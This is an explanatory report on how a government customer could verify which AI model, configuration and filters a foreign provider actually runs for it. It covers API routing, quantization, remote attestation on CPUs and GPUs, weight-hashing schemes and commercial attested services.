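# Can a government verify which AI model a foreign provider is running for it?

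## What runs behind a hosted model, and who controls it

The user of a hosted AI model sends text over a network to computers that someone else owns and operates, and gets text back. Companies offer many of the strongest language models only in this form because they do not release the weights. These are the numbers, learned in training, that together with the network's architecture define a model. A government that wants such a model from a foreign company depends on a program it cannot inspect, often in a building it cannot enter. Researchers on model verification study whether such a customer can find out by technical means what is running there.

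The customer government is the state that uses the model and wants to check it. The provider is the foreign company that owns or serves the model. The host runs the physical servers, and can be the provider, a cloud company such as Microsoft, or the customer government.

The usual worry is model substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it promised, or an altered version of it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point to ordinary commercial motives. A smaller model costs less to run, and a service under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. A government may also fear that another state has influence over the provider, but the technical problem of detecting a substitution is the same.

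Suppose a ministry uses a hosted model to answer citizens' letters. Before the launch, its staff tested and approved a combination of one named model version, one system prompt (instructions that go in front of every letter, such as "cite the regulation and never promise a payment") and one safety filter (a separate program that screens requests or answers). When a citizen receives a reply about housing benefit months later, the ministry would like to confirm that the approved combination produced it.

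### From letter to reply

The ministry's computer sends the letter, the model's name and the ministry's system prompt to the provider's API, an interface for programs rather than people. The stages that follow overlap somewhat in practice.

| Stage | Who can change it | What the ministry sees |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to a model and a machine | Provider and host; the ministry picks a name and sometimes a region | The model name in the reply, which the provider's servers write |
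| System prompt | The ministry writes its own; the provider can add to it | Its own part |
| Input filter | Provider or host; the ministry can adjust some settings | A refusal, sometimes with a category |
| Weights and number format | Whoever serves the model | Nothing directly |
| Sampling | Provider; the ministry sets some parameters on some models | The settings it sent |
| Output filter | Provider or host | A delayed, cut-off or withheld reply |
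| Logging | Provider and host, within the contract | The published terms |

Some model names refer to a fixed version, while others refer to whichever version the provider currently assigns to them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers the name "chat-latest" for the newest model in ChatGPT, and according to its *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind that name in August, October and November 2026. A ministry that approves such a name is also approving any model the provider later assigns to it. A fixed version is better, but the provider still decides when to retire it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave users of some older image models six months' notice, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retirement dates.

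A provider can also change the service behind a model's name without changing the name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, handled images. The names stayed the same, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the ministry had approved GPT-6 Sol for scanned letters on 24 September, it would have been using a somewhat different system two days later.

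A provider can also choose the model based on the content of the request. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the app had begun sending individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. The Decoder, a news site, reported that users learned of the switch only if they asked. Such a router would catch letters about debt or bereavement, although this one was part of the ChatGPT app, not the API.

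Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more open about its own version. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged request in its apps can fall back to a less capable model, and that the app then shows a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers get a refusal unless they opt in to a fallback. *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic developer guide, explains that customers who opt in can name their own substitutes or accept a default routing, which Anthropic sets on its servers and does not publish for each model. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

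All this visibility depends on a field that the provider fills in. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of how to audit vendors, lists as one threat a vendor that serves another model but returns the requested name. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this, but a customer who doubts the provider cannot use the field to confirm which model is running.

Next the servers assemble the text that goes into the model. They put the ministry's system prompt before the letter, and the provider may have put its own instructions before that. Even a small addition can affect the model's performance. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, according to its *An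 update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The API was unaffected, so a ministry that builds its own letter tool on the API carries less of this risk than one that buys a finished assistant. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. Grok's maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

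Filters run before and after the model. Microsoft's cloud runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classification models, according to *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*. Customers can configure their own filter, but most cannot switch off the default one without special approval, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation and support site. Anthropic's classifiers screen everything that goes into the model, including files and search results, so a paragraph in a citizen's attachment could trigger one. Anthropic keeps retuning these classifiers and also weighs "account trust signals", which suggests that the same letter could be treated differently when sent from two different accounts. When a request is refused, the API customer receives a category and an explanation, but the documented fields include no version number for the classifier. The ministry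 can therefore see that a filter acted but not whether it is the filter it approved. At OpenAI, an additional check on some biology and cybersecurity requests can delay or withhold an answer, according to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

Inference, the running of the trained model, happens between the filters and is the part the ministry can see least. A host can store the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, at different levels of precision. Rounding them to eight or four bits, called quantization, saves memory and money but shifts the answers slightly. To find out how often something changes at this level while the model's name stays the same, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints at ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights are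 public, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method cannot tell a new model from a new software version, so the 37 changes can't all be assumed to be model substitutions. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Sampling software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, and the temperature setting controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. The probabilities themselves also vary slightly between identical requests, because they depend on which other requests share the batch and which chips do the arithmetic. So the ministry cannot check the model just by sending Tuesday's letter again and comparing the replies. OpenAI (2023)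 once recommended using the "system_fingerprint" field in the reply to spot changes in its backend, but warned that it did not guarantee identical output. Customers of the newest models have fewer ways to check. In a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the top 20 candidate tokens. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns none and does not accept a custom temperature.

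The output filter can interrupt a reply partway through. If the ministry has opted in to Anthropic's fallback and streams its replies, the substitute model continues from the partial text. A letter to a citizen can then contain sentences from two models, with a marker where the second model takes over.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for an exemption, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models after written notice. The ministry's logs may therefore include citizens' letters. The provider's internal records are presumably also the best evidence of what ran on Tuesday, but the provider controls them, and it is the party the ministry wants to check.

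### Identity, configuration and behaviour

The ministry's question is really three, and different evidence bears on each.

Identity means which weights ran. It includes quantization, which changes the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) separates claims about an exact released set of weights (a checkpoint), a named variant, and a model family. The ministry tested a checkpoint, so proof that some model in the same family answered would be of little use to it.

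Configuration is everything around the weights, including the system prompt, filters, routing and sampling settings. Behaviour is what the whole system will do with the next letter. In the Claude Code episode, adding one line to the prompt made the same models worse at programming, and a check of the weights alone would not have detected the change.

Tests made from outside tend not to distinguish a change of model from a change in its configuration. Cai and colleagues define honest service as a match between the promised and actual probability distributions over answers, and Chauvin and colleagues treat a new system prompt, extra training and a change of chips as changes worth reporting. From an alarm raised by such a test, the ministry would learn that something had changed, but not what. Behaviour is even harder to verify. A perfect match on weights and configuration would establish that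 the ministry is using the system it tested, but a letter about housing benefit may still be unlike anything in the tests.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and if the hash function is secure, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A ministry that has the weights file and the hash of the approved version can easily hash the file and check that the two strings match.

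A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this message. The signature establishes who vouches for a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

A commitment is a published value, often a hash with some random data mixed in, that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. It prevents the provider from later claiming, without being detected, that it meant different weights. A commitment alone does not show that those weights produced any particular reply.

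A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer meant to keep out even the machine's operator. The chip encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only for computation, according to *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND. The chip can also sign a report of which software the enclave loaded so that someone far away can check it, a process called remote attestation. RAND uses "attestation" more loosely, for technical assurances about a system's properties, including properties such as fairness that a chip's report does not cover.

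A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the model weights matching a given cryptographic commitment produced this reply to this letter. Cai and colleagues warn that such proofs add substantial overhead for large models.

The provider has to take part in nearly all of this verification. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes schemes that need the provider's participation, because they rely on commitments, shared random seeds or trusted hardware, from audits that a client can run alone on the returned text. The ministry can start the audits at any time, but it has to negotiate with the provider to use the other schemes.

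### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the ministry has an account with the provider and connects to its servers abroad. It controls little beyond its own system prompt and the settings the API accepts. A promise about location may cover storage but not processing. OpenAI lets approved customers store their content in the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and several other countries but does not offer processing there, so a ministry's letter can be stored in Britain while inference happens elsewhere.

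The ministry can also rent the provider's model from a cloud company with data centres in the ministry's own country. Microsoft lets customers choose whether processing can happen in any of its regions worldwide, only within a data zone such as the European Union's, or only in a single region. Global deployments receive new models first, so a ministry that insists on one region may have to wait for them. The EU zone covered nine countries in May 2026, and Microsoft may add more without notice.

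Running a model on domestic machines does not guarantee domestic control, either. InfoQ (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic remained the independent processor of prompts and outputs for Claude models "hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud. Flagged content could leave that cloud for review by Anthropic's staff, and no European data zone existed for Claude. Using a model through a cloud company can also change the configuration. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, maintains software that records which model served each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the software ignores the fallback option when it reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

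With sealed weights, the provider delivers an encrypted model to a state-run data centre, where the machines decrypt it only inside a secure enclave. The enclave is meant primarily to stop the state's own administrators from copying the weights, but the same hardware could also report to the ministry what it has loaded. The state also controls the building and the network. If it cuts the outside connection, the provider can change the system only by handing over an update for the ministry's staff to install. The provider still controls what the model and its updates contain.

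Finally, the state can download a model with public weights and run it itself. It then picks the filter, writes the whole system prompt, keeps the logs, and can check the weights file against the publisher's hash. This option comes closest to settling which model is running and how it is configured, but it excludes models whose makers publish no weights. However, many users run quantized copies made by someone other than the publisher, and the publisher's hash cannot be used to check those. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized copies in public registries that do not work, and cites a test by Liu and Tsai of whether such files can be reproduced bit for bit from the publisher's originals.

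A state that pays a third party to run public weights loses most of these advantages. Li and colleagues counted 23 providers for DeepSeek-V3/R1, and observed that hosts of the same nominal model differ in quantization, safety wrappers and the length of text they accept. *DiFR* (2025) reports a small audit that sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with random sampling turned off. Some hosts diverged from the reference copy much more than others. Heavy quantization could explain a large gap, but so could a harmless difference in how a host splits text into tokens or formats the conversation, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

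## What technical specifications say remote attestation can show

Remote attestation gives the ministry evidence about the provider's machine, so the ministry does not have to guess from the model's answers. The machine's chip signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023 as an informational document, not a standard. It defines roles but does not fix a message format. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send the attester a citizen's letter.

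The AI provider's server is the attester and the ministry is the relying party. An endorser, typically the chip maker, vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider, typically the software maker, supplies the hashes the verifier should expect. If the software is secret, only the AI provider can supply those hashes.

The ministry also has to decide who verifies the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport" model, in which the server gets a result from a verifier and shows it to customers, and a "background-check" model, in which the customer receives the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier. A ministry with competent staff can run the verifier itself and so has one fewer party to trust.

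### From launch to signed report

Cloud companies run most customers' software in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. The program that controls them, the hypervisor, can normally read and change everything inside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are server processor features, turn a whole virtual machine into a secure enclave, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) notes that developers no longer need to write special programs for this, as they did for Intel's older SGX enclaves.

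Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describe how the AMD version takes its measurement. A small security processor on the chip loads the virtual machine one page of memory at a time and updates a running hash after each page:

new hash = SHA-384(previous hash, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each step includes the previous result, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system (the kernel), the kernel's startup settings and the initial state of the processor. It leaves out whatever the machine loads after startup, from disk or over the network.

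According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), Intel TDX stores a fixed hash of the virtual firmware in one register when it creates a virtual machine, and provides four more registers for software that loads later. Software can add to these four registers but cannot reset them, because each update hashes the old value together with the new data. An operating system can use them to log every file it opens. The host cannot remove an entry from this log without detection, but someone still has to read the log and know which files belong there.

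The measurement alone could be a recording of an old one, so the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, with each request. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the reply as

attestation = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where the signature uses a secret key that the hardware protects. If the right nonce comes back, the machine signed the report after the ministry asked for it. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values can be much older than the signature. On an AMD machine that started three weeks ago, a fresh report contains a three-week-old measurement, and if someone has broken into the running system since then, the measurement is still the same.

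The signature is only useful if the ministry knows whose key made it. AMD burns secrets into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives its signing key from those secrets and its firmware version. AMD certifies that key, and the certificate chain ends at a root key that AMD keeps. On Intel platforms, a separate small enclave signs the report, and its certificates lead back to Intel. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel supplies the means to confirm that a report came from a genuine Intel platform, but customers have to judge the contents themselves.

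Asad and colleagues recommend that a verifier keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false key during a download. The verifier should also consult AMD's list of revoked certificates and reject firmware with known vulnerabilities. It then checks that the operator has left debugging mode off, that the nonce matches, and that the measurement equals the expected value.

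Working out the expected measurement is the hard part. If the software is public, the ministry can build it from source and compute the hash, provided the build gives exactly the same bytes each time. Even a different timestamp inside one file would change the hash. AMD also lets the software's owner sign the expected measurement in advance, and the chip blocks any launch that does not match. A verifier can then check who signed instead of tracking every version. This would suit the ministry poorly, because if it accepted anything the provider signed, it would also approve every later version the provider signs.

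Asad and colleagues state that users of SEV-SNP still have to trust AMD, the software inside the virtual machine, and whoever physically holds the server. The design treats the hypervisor as hostile but assumes that the company housing the machine will not use special equipment to attack the chip or its memory. Researchers have carried out such attacks in laboratories. If the provider runs its own servers, the ministry has to trust the company it is checking not to do the same.

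The sealed-weights arrangement reverses this. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues list, a model owner releases the decryption key only after the customer's machine has passed attestation. The provider is then the relying party and has to worry about what the state might do to the hardware.

### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the processor's protection. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs how the mode works on an H100. It requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. At startup, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, then agrees on a shared secret with the driver in the virtual machine.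 The GPU and driver use keys derived from that secret to encrypt what they send each other. Data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, and the threat model does not cover someone opening the chip package to read it.

The GPU produces its own attestation report, signed with a key that it derives from an identity NVIDIA burned into the chip. Much of the rest of the design is not public. Gu and colleagues had to work partly from NVIDIA's patents, and they could not be certain which component generates the report, because a company talk named one and the patents named another. They see no difference for security, since both components sit inside the trusted boundary, but their difficulty suggests how little an outside government could inspect.

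NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of a GPU attestation result, including whether the nonce matches, which driver and firmware versions are present, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. The listed claims do not cover model weights. NVIDIA publishes and signs the reference values itself, so it both vouches for the hardware and defines what counts as a correct result.

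The ministry needs the processor's report and the GPU's report together. Intel's (2026) guide to its Trust Authority verification service describes how the service combines them. Software in the virtual machine collects both pieces of evidence and sends them to Intel. Intel checks the processor evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and places NVIDIA's signed answer inside its own signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can have a local program check the GPU evidence, but that program still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

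*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a simpler route for the customer. Its virtual machine checks the GPU and starts the model server only if the check succeeds. The processor also measures the checking program, so the customer can verify the processor's report and leave the GPU check to that program, but then depends on the program being correct.

This encryption takes time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also from Confidential.ai, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on one server with and without the confidential modes of its Intel processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. The table gives the loss in output tokens per second.

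| Model and hardware | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 GPUs | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | about 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 4 GPUs | the same | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 GPUs | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 GPU, standard serving software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 1 GPU, patched serving software | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 1 to 32 requests at once | none measurable |

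MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters, so the low figures are not limited to small models. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, and almost all the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and standard software sends many small commands. One server program issued about 185 for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51 milliseconds. The standard software in the Qwen3-8B test also left the GPU idle while each new token travelled back to the processor, and a patch fixed that.

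Traffic between GPUs adds a separate overhead that patches do not remove. It is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so longer answers spread it over more tokens. The ministry's letters are probably at the short, unfavourable end, since 256 tokens is fewer than 200 words of English. The 14.4% figure comes from a single run, with noise of around two percentage points, whereas the figures for 2,048 tokens are medians of repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the startup of the confidential machine.

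### Binding the weights

A ministry could check the processor and the GPU and still not know which model is running. Weights are too large to fit in the image a virtual machine starts from, so the server loads them from disk afterwards, and the launch measurement does not include them.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from secure enclaves, has published a way around this called Modelwrap. It is designed so that the launch measurement covers both the hash of the weights and a mechanism that rejects any data that doesn't match that hash.

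Modelwrap prepares each model version once. It downloads the version from Hugging Face, a public library of models, checks the files against the library's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes. It hashes each 4-kilobyte block of the image, groups the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating until one 32-byte root hash remains. Each block holds 128 hashes, so the roughly 34 million data blocks in 140 gigabytes of weights need about 267,000 blocks of hashes, then 2,087, then 17, then one. The tree therefore adds only about 0.8% to the size of the image.

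Tinfoil puts the root hash into the kernel's startup settings. The processor measures those settings at launch, so the signed report depends on every byte of the weights, even though the machine has not read any of them yet.

When the model server later reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block. It hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the measured value. If they differ, the server gets a read error instead of data. The server program needs no changes. Android phones have used the same technique since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

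Tinfoil rejected the simpler approach of checking a signature on the weights once after download, because a hostile hypervisor could alter the disk after the check. Other designs rely on a check at startup. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, a measured loader compares the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the configuration with expected hashes before the server may load the model. Duddu and He's prototype hashes the weights once at startup. A startup check is as strong as checking every read if the server uses a checked copy already in encrypted memory, where the host cannot swap it. If the server reads the weights from disk again, the host could swap them after the check.

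Modelwrap's checks make loading from disk about 80% slower, but they don't affect speed once the weights are on the GPU. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to prepare an image of Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model.

For a model with public weights, the ministry can run Modelwrap itself and compare root hashes. A match means that the server can read only the published files from that disk. dm-verity does not control what the server does with the weights after reading them. The server could still quantize them in memory, so the measurement must also cover the server program and its settings.

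If the weights are private, the provider builds the image and the ministry sees only the root hash. The ministry cannot identify the model from the hash, but it can check whether the hash has changed since it tested the model. That is a large part of what the ministry wanted to know, since its staff approved the model based only on its answers.

### Prompts, filters and the connection

The rest of the configuration has the same problem. An attestation report covers a component only if something measures it, and when a provider designs its system, it decides which components are measured.

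Most server software comes in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how the Confidential Containers project extends attestation to them. The host gives the virtual machine a policy that lists the permitted containers, and the attestation report includes a hash of that policy. A small program inside the machine checks the policy against the hash and launches only the listed containers. The customer has to verify the launch measurement, the policy's hash and the container's hash. Without checking the policy's hash, the customer would not know whether the host had supplied a policy that permits more containers.

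A filter can run in such a container. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an open-source wrapper program that includes the filter and its settings and through which every request and answer passes. For each answer, the enclave issues a new report containing a hash of the request and the response. The ministry could use this report to confirm that the filter it approved had screened a particular letter about housing benefit. The model behind the filter can stay private, so the report would not identify the weights. If the wrapper instead sent the text to a filtering service on another machine, the report would show only that the wrapper contained the instruction to call that service.

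The ministry sends its own system prompt with each request, so no launch measurement can include it, and the ministry needs assurance that nobody alters it on the way. The measured software can include a fixed prompt from the provider. Duddu and He go further and sign a statement that ties the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt to the output. Showing that there is no additional prompt is harder, because the ministry would have to know that measured code assembles the entire input, and then read that code.

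Signatures without an enclave do little to verify which model is running. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme that signs the link between an API request and its answer, which can expose an intermediary that rewrites messages. Its stated non-goals include proving exactly which weights were used and that there were no hidden prompts.

Even a perfect report describes one machine, and the reply might come from another. A dishonest provider could keep a correctly configured server for inspections and send the letters to a cheaper one. The standard remedy uses a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data before the chip signs the report. The machine generates a new key pair for the encrypted connection and puts a hash of the public key in this field. If the ministry's software finds the same public key at the other end of its connection, the connection ends inside the attested machine.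 The field also has to carry the nonce, and if the machine needs to include more data, it can hash a longer document and enter that hash instead. The ministry can't confirm where its connection ends this way if encryption stops at an ordinary gateway in front of the enclave. It also needs to know that the measured software answers letters itself rather than forwarding them.

### What a valid report leaves open

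Once all these checks succeed, the ministry knows that a genuine chip with a particular firmware version started a virtual machine from particular bytes, and that the machine supplied particular data when it asked for the report. Asad and colleagues also note that a report cannot rule out errors in the code, a compromise of the machine after launch, or leaks through side channels such as the timing of operations.

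If the weights and all the software are public, the ministry can reproduce every hash and know what is running, as long as the hardware is sound. Secret software is a much bigger obstacle than secret weights, because a hash of secret weights at least identifies a fixed set of numbers. A secret program could include instructions to treat one customer's account differently or to load another model after a certain date, and its measurement would still be correct every time. Imamura traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who observed that a program's hash identifies it without guaranteeing anything about what it does.

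Gloria Z draws a related distinction between running one's own software on someone else's computer and using a provider's software. Confidential computing developed around the first case, in which the customer knows what the program does and only wants proof that nobody has changed it. The ministry did not write the provider's software, and proof that the code is unaltered is equally valid whether the code protects citizens' letters or keeps copies of them.

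*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, concludes that opaque hashes are of no use against a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. It recommends that vendors either undergo one trusted audit that all customers can rely on or publish the programs they deploy. Publication works best with a transparency log, a public record that the operator cannot rewrite. An operator that deploys a malicious version cannot later hide it, though the log does not ensure that anyone has examined the software.

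Imamura proposes a way to audit source code that a provider refuses to publish. One enclave compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. A second enclave runs automated audits on the same source and signs the results. The customer checks that both statements refer to the same source and that the finished program is the one now running. The compiling and auditing tools have to be public, or the customer would be trusting another secret program. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a scanner for security mistakes, on Python code.

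Imamura points out that a developer using this scheme can run many audits and show only the flattering ones, so a ministry should specify in advance which audits it requires. The choice of audit also matters, because a scanner like Bandit looks for common mistakes and may miss a deliberate rule that sends some accounts to a cheaper model.

Everything above depends on trusting the chip makers. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves in AI governance. That difficulty is awkward for a government that fears American pressure on an American provider, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American too. The Trusted Computing Group article says there is some protection when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate companies, since they would have to collude to deceive a customer. But it adds that cloud providers increasingly make their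 own chips.

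## What attested AI services in use let a customer check

Several companies already run AI models inside secure enclaves and give customers attestation reports to check. A ministry could buy some of these services today. Apple, Google and Meta built theirs for consumers' phones, but those systems show how much a large provider has been willing to disclose. Nearly all of these companies set out to keep users' text secret from whoever runs the servers, and identifying the model was at most a secondary aim.

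### Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, sells a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer runs a small Cohere program, called the proxy, on its own machines. Before sending any text, the proxy requests evidence from the vault, and it does not connect if a check fails. The measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the inference program, the policy on which containers may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver.

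On AMD processors, the proxy checks the raw evidence itself and relies on NVIDIA's service only for the GPU. On Intel processors, it accepts Intel's signed token. Every reply also comes with an attestation certificate, which the ministry could file with the letter as better evidence of what ran that day than an ordinary API offers.

Cohere publishes the vault's source code and says that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. It also publishes the expected measurements as signed releases and records them in Rekor, a public log. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that customers still have to trust certain low-level firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform without being able to read their code. On Microsoft's cloud, the AMD chip's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft firmware, according to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*. That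 firmware runs a simulated security chip, which then records the kernel and the rest of the system, so the ministry depends on Microsoft for an accurate record.

The ministry would also have to watch for updates. The proxy downloads new lists of approved measurements and installs them if Cohere's signature is valid, so it will accept a new version of the vault as soon as Cohere approves one. Each result includes the version and hash of the list the proxy used. The ministry could save those values on the day of the test and compare them later to find out whether the vault is still the system its staff tested. Neither the automatic check nor the green shield in Cohere's app makes this comparison. Cohere calls the shield informational because nothing ties it to the customer's actual connection.

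Cohere does not list the weights, the system prompt or any safety filter among the measured items. The evidence does verify the contents of the machine's main file system, using the same block-by-block checking as Modelwrap. It would therefore cover the weights if Cohere stored them there, but Cohere does not say where it stores them. The substitution Cohere promises to detect is a swap of the inference code. Before signing a contract, a ministry could reasonably ask whether the evidence also covers the model.

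The choice of models is also narrow. In December 2026, every model listed in Cohere's *Supported Models* ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the largest models. The list included some of Cohere's smaller models and open ones such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but not Command, Cohere's family of general-purpose language models. All the vaults were in the United States, with the European Union and Canada "coming soon". Cohere signs the Command weights it publishes on Hugging Face (*Securing AI supply chains*, 2025). The signature helps a state that downloads those weights and runs them itself, but it provides no evidence about what a hosted service has loaded.

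### Hosts of open-weight models

Hosts of open-weight models are in the best position to offer full verification, and Tinfoil comes closest with Modelwrap. In a 2025 guide, Tinfoil also showed customers how to download an enclave image and check a signed record of it. The record links the image to a build from a public code repository and lists the image's expected measurements. Together, the two techniques would let a ministry trace the model from the files on Hugging Face to the server that handles its requests.

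Phala, another host, attests mainly to its gateway, the program that receives requests. Phala says its report identifies the gateway and the keys it uses to sign a receipt for each reply, and gives the repository and exact version of the gateway's source code. In a sample report Phala published, however, the fields for the hash and origin of the built program are empty, so a customer would have to link the source to the running program using the raw hardware evidence. None of the listed fields identifies the weights, and a gateway can pass requests on to a model on a different machine.

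Prem, a third host, is more open about the limits of its checks. Its verifier runs on the customer's side and blocks the request if the check fails, although a developer can turn it off with one setting. Prem warns that attestation does not prove every detail of scheduling or load balancing. A gateway that handles only encrypted text routes the request by the model name the customer asked for. Prem tells customers not to treat the model name in the reply as evidence.

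### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop (Apple, *Private Cloud Compute*). Google followed with a system that serves Gemini models to its Pixel phones (Google, *Private AI Compute in the cloud*, 2025). Meta's system handles tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages (Meta, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). At the end of 2025, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* compared the three and concluded that users could not fully verify any of them. The table combines that comparison with the companies' own accounts and the scope of a review of Meta's system by the security firm NCC Group (2025).

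| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The user's device, against a public log | The phone checks the first server; servers check each other against Google's internal values | The phone, against a third party's ledger |
| Could outsiders rebuild the software at the end of 2025? | No; Apple had published some source code | No; Google had published no source code | Not fully |
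| Weights | Protected against tampering on the server; Apple promised to log measurements of code | Ledger lists hashes of server programs | Reviewers examined which models the service uses |
| System prompt and filters | Not among the items Apple promised to log | Not among the items in the ledger | Reviewers examined log proofs for prompts, and the models that screen answers |

Meta went furthest in making configuration checkable. The scope of the review suggests that its prompts go into the log. If they do, an outsider could notice a changed system prompt, which none of the other services makes possible.

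Apple also tries to hide who is sending each request, so that a secret rule against a particular customer would be useless. A relay run by another company removes the device's network address, a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without linking it to a user, and only a small group of servers can decrypt it. A ministry would be harder to disguise than an iPhone owner, because the server has to read a letter to answer it, and a letter that cites a country's housing law reveals a lot about its sender. But a program that looked for such letters would have to be in the log, where someone might find it.

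In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres to run models it had built with technology from the Gemini family. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. If a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple requires its attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that one corrupt or compromised chip maker could not fake a report alone. However, Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

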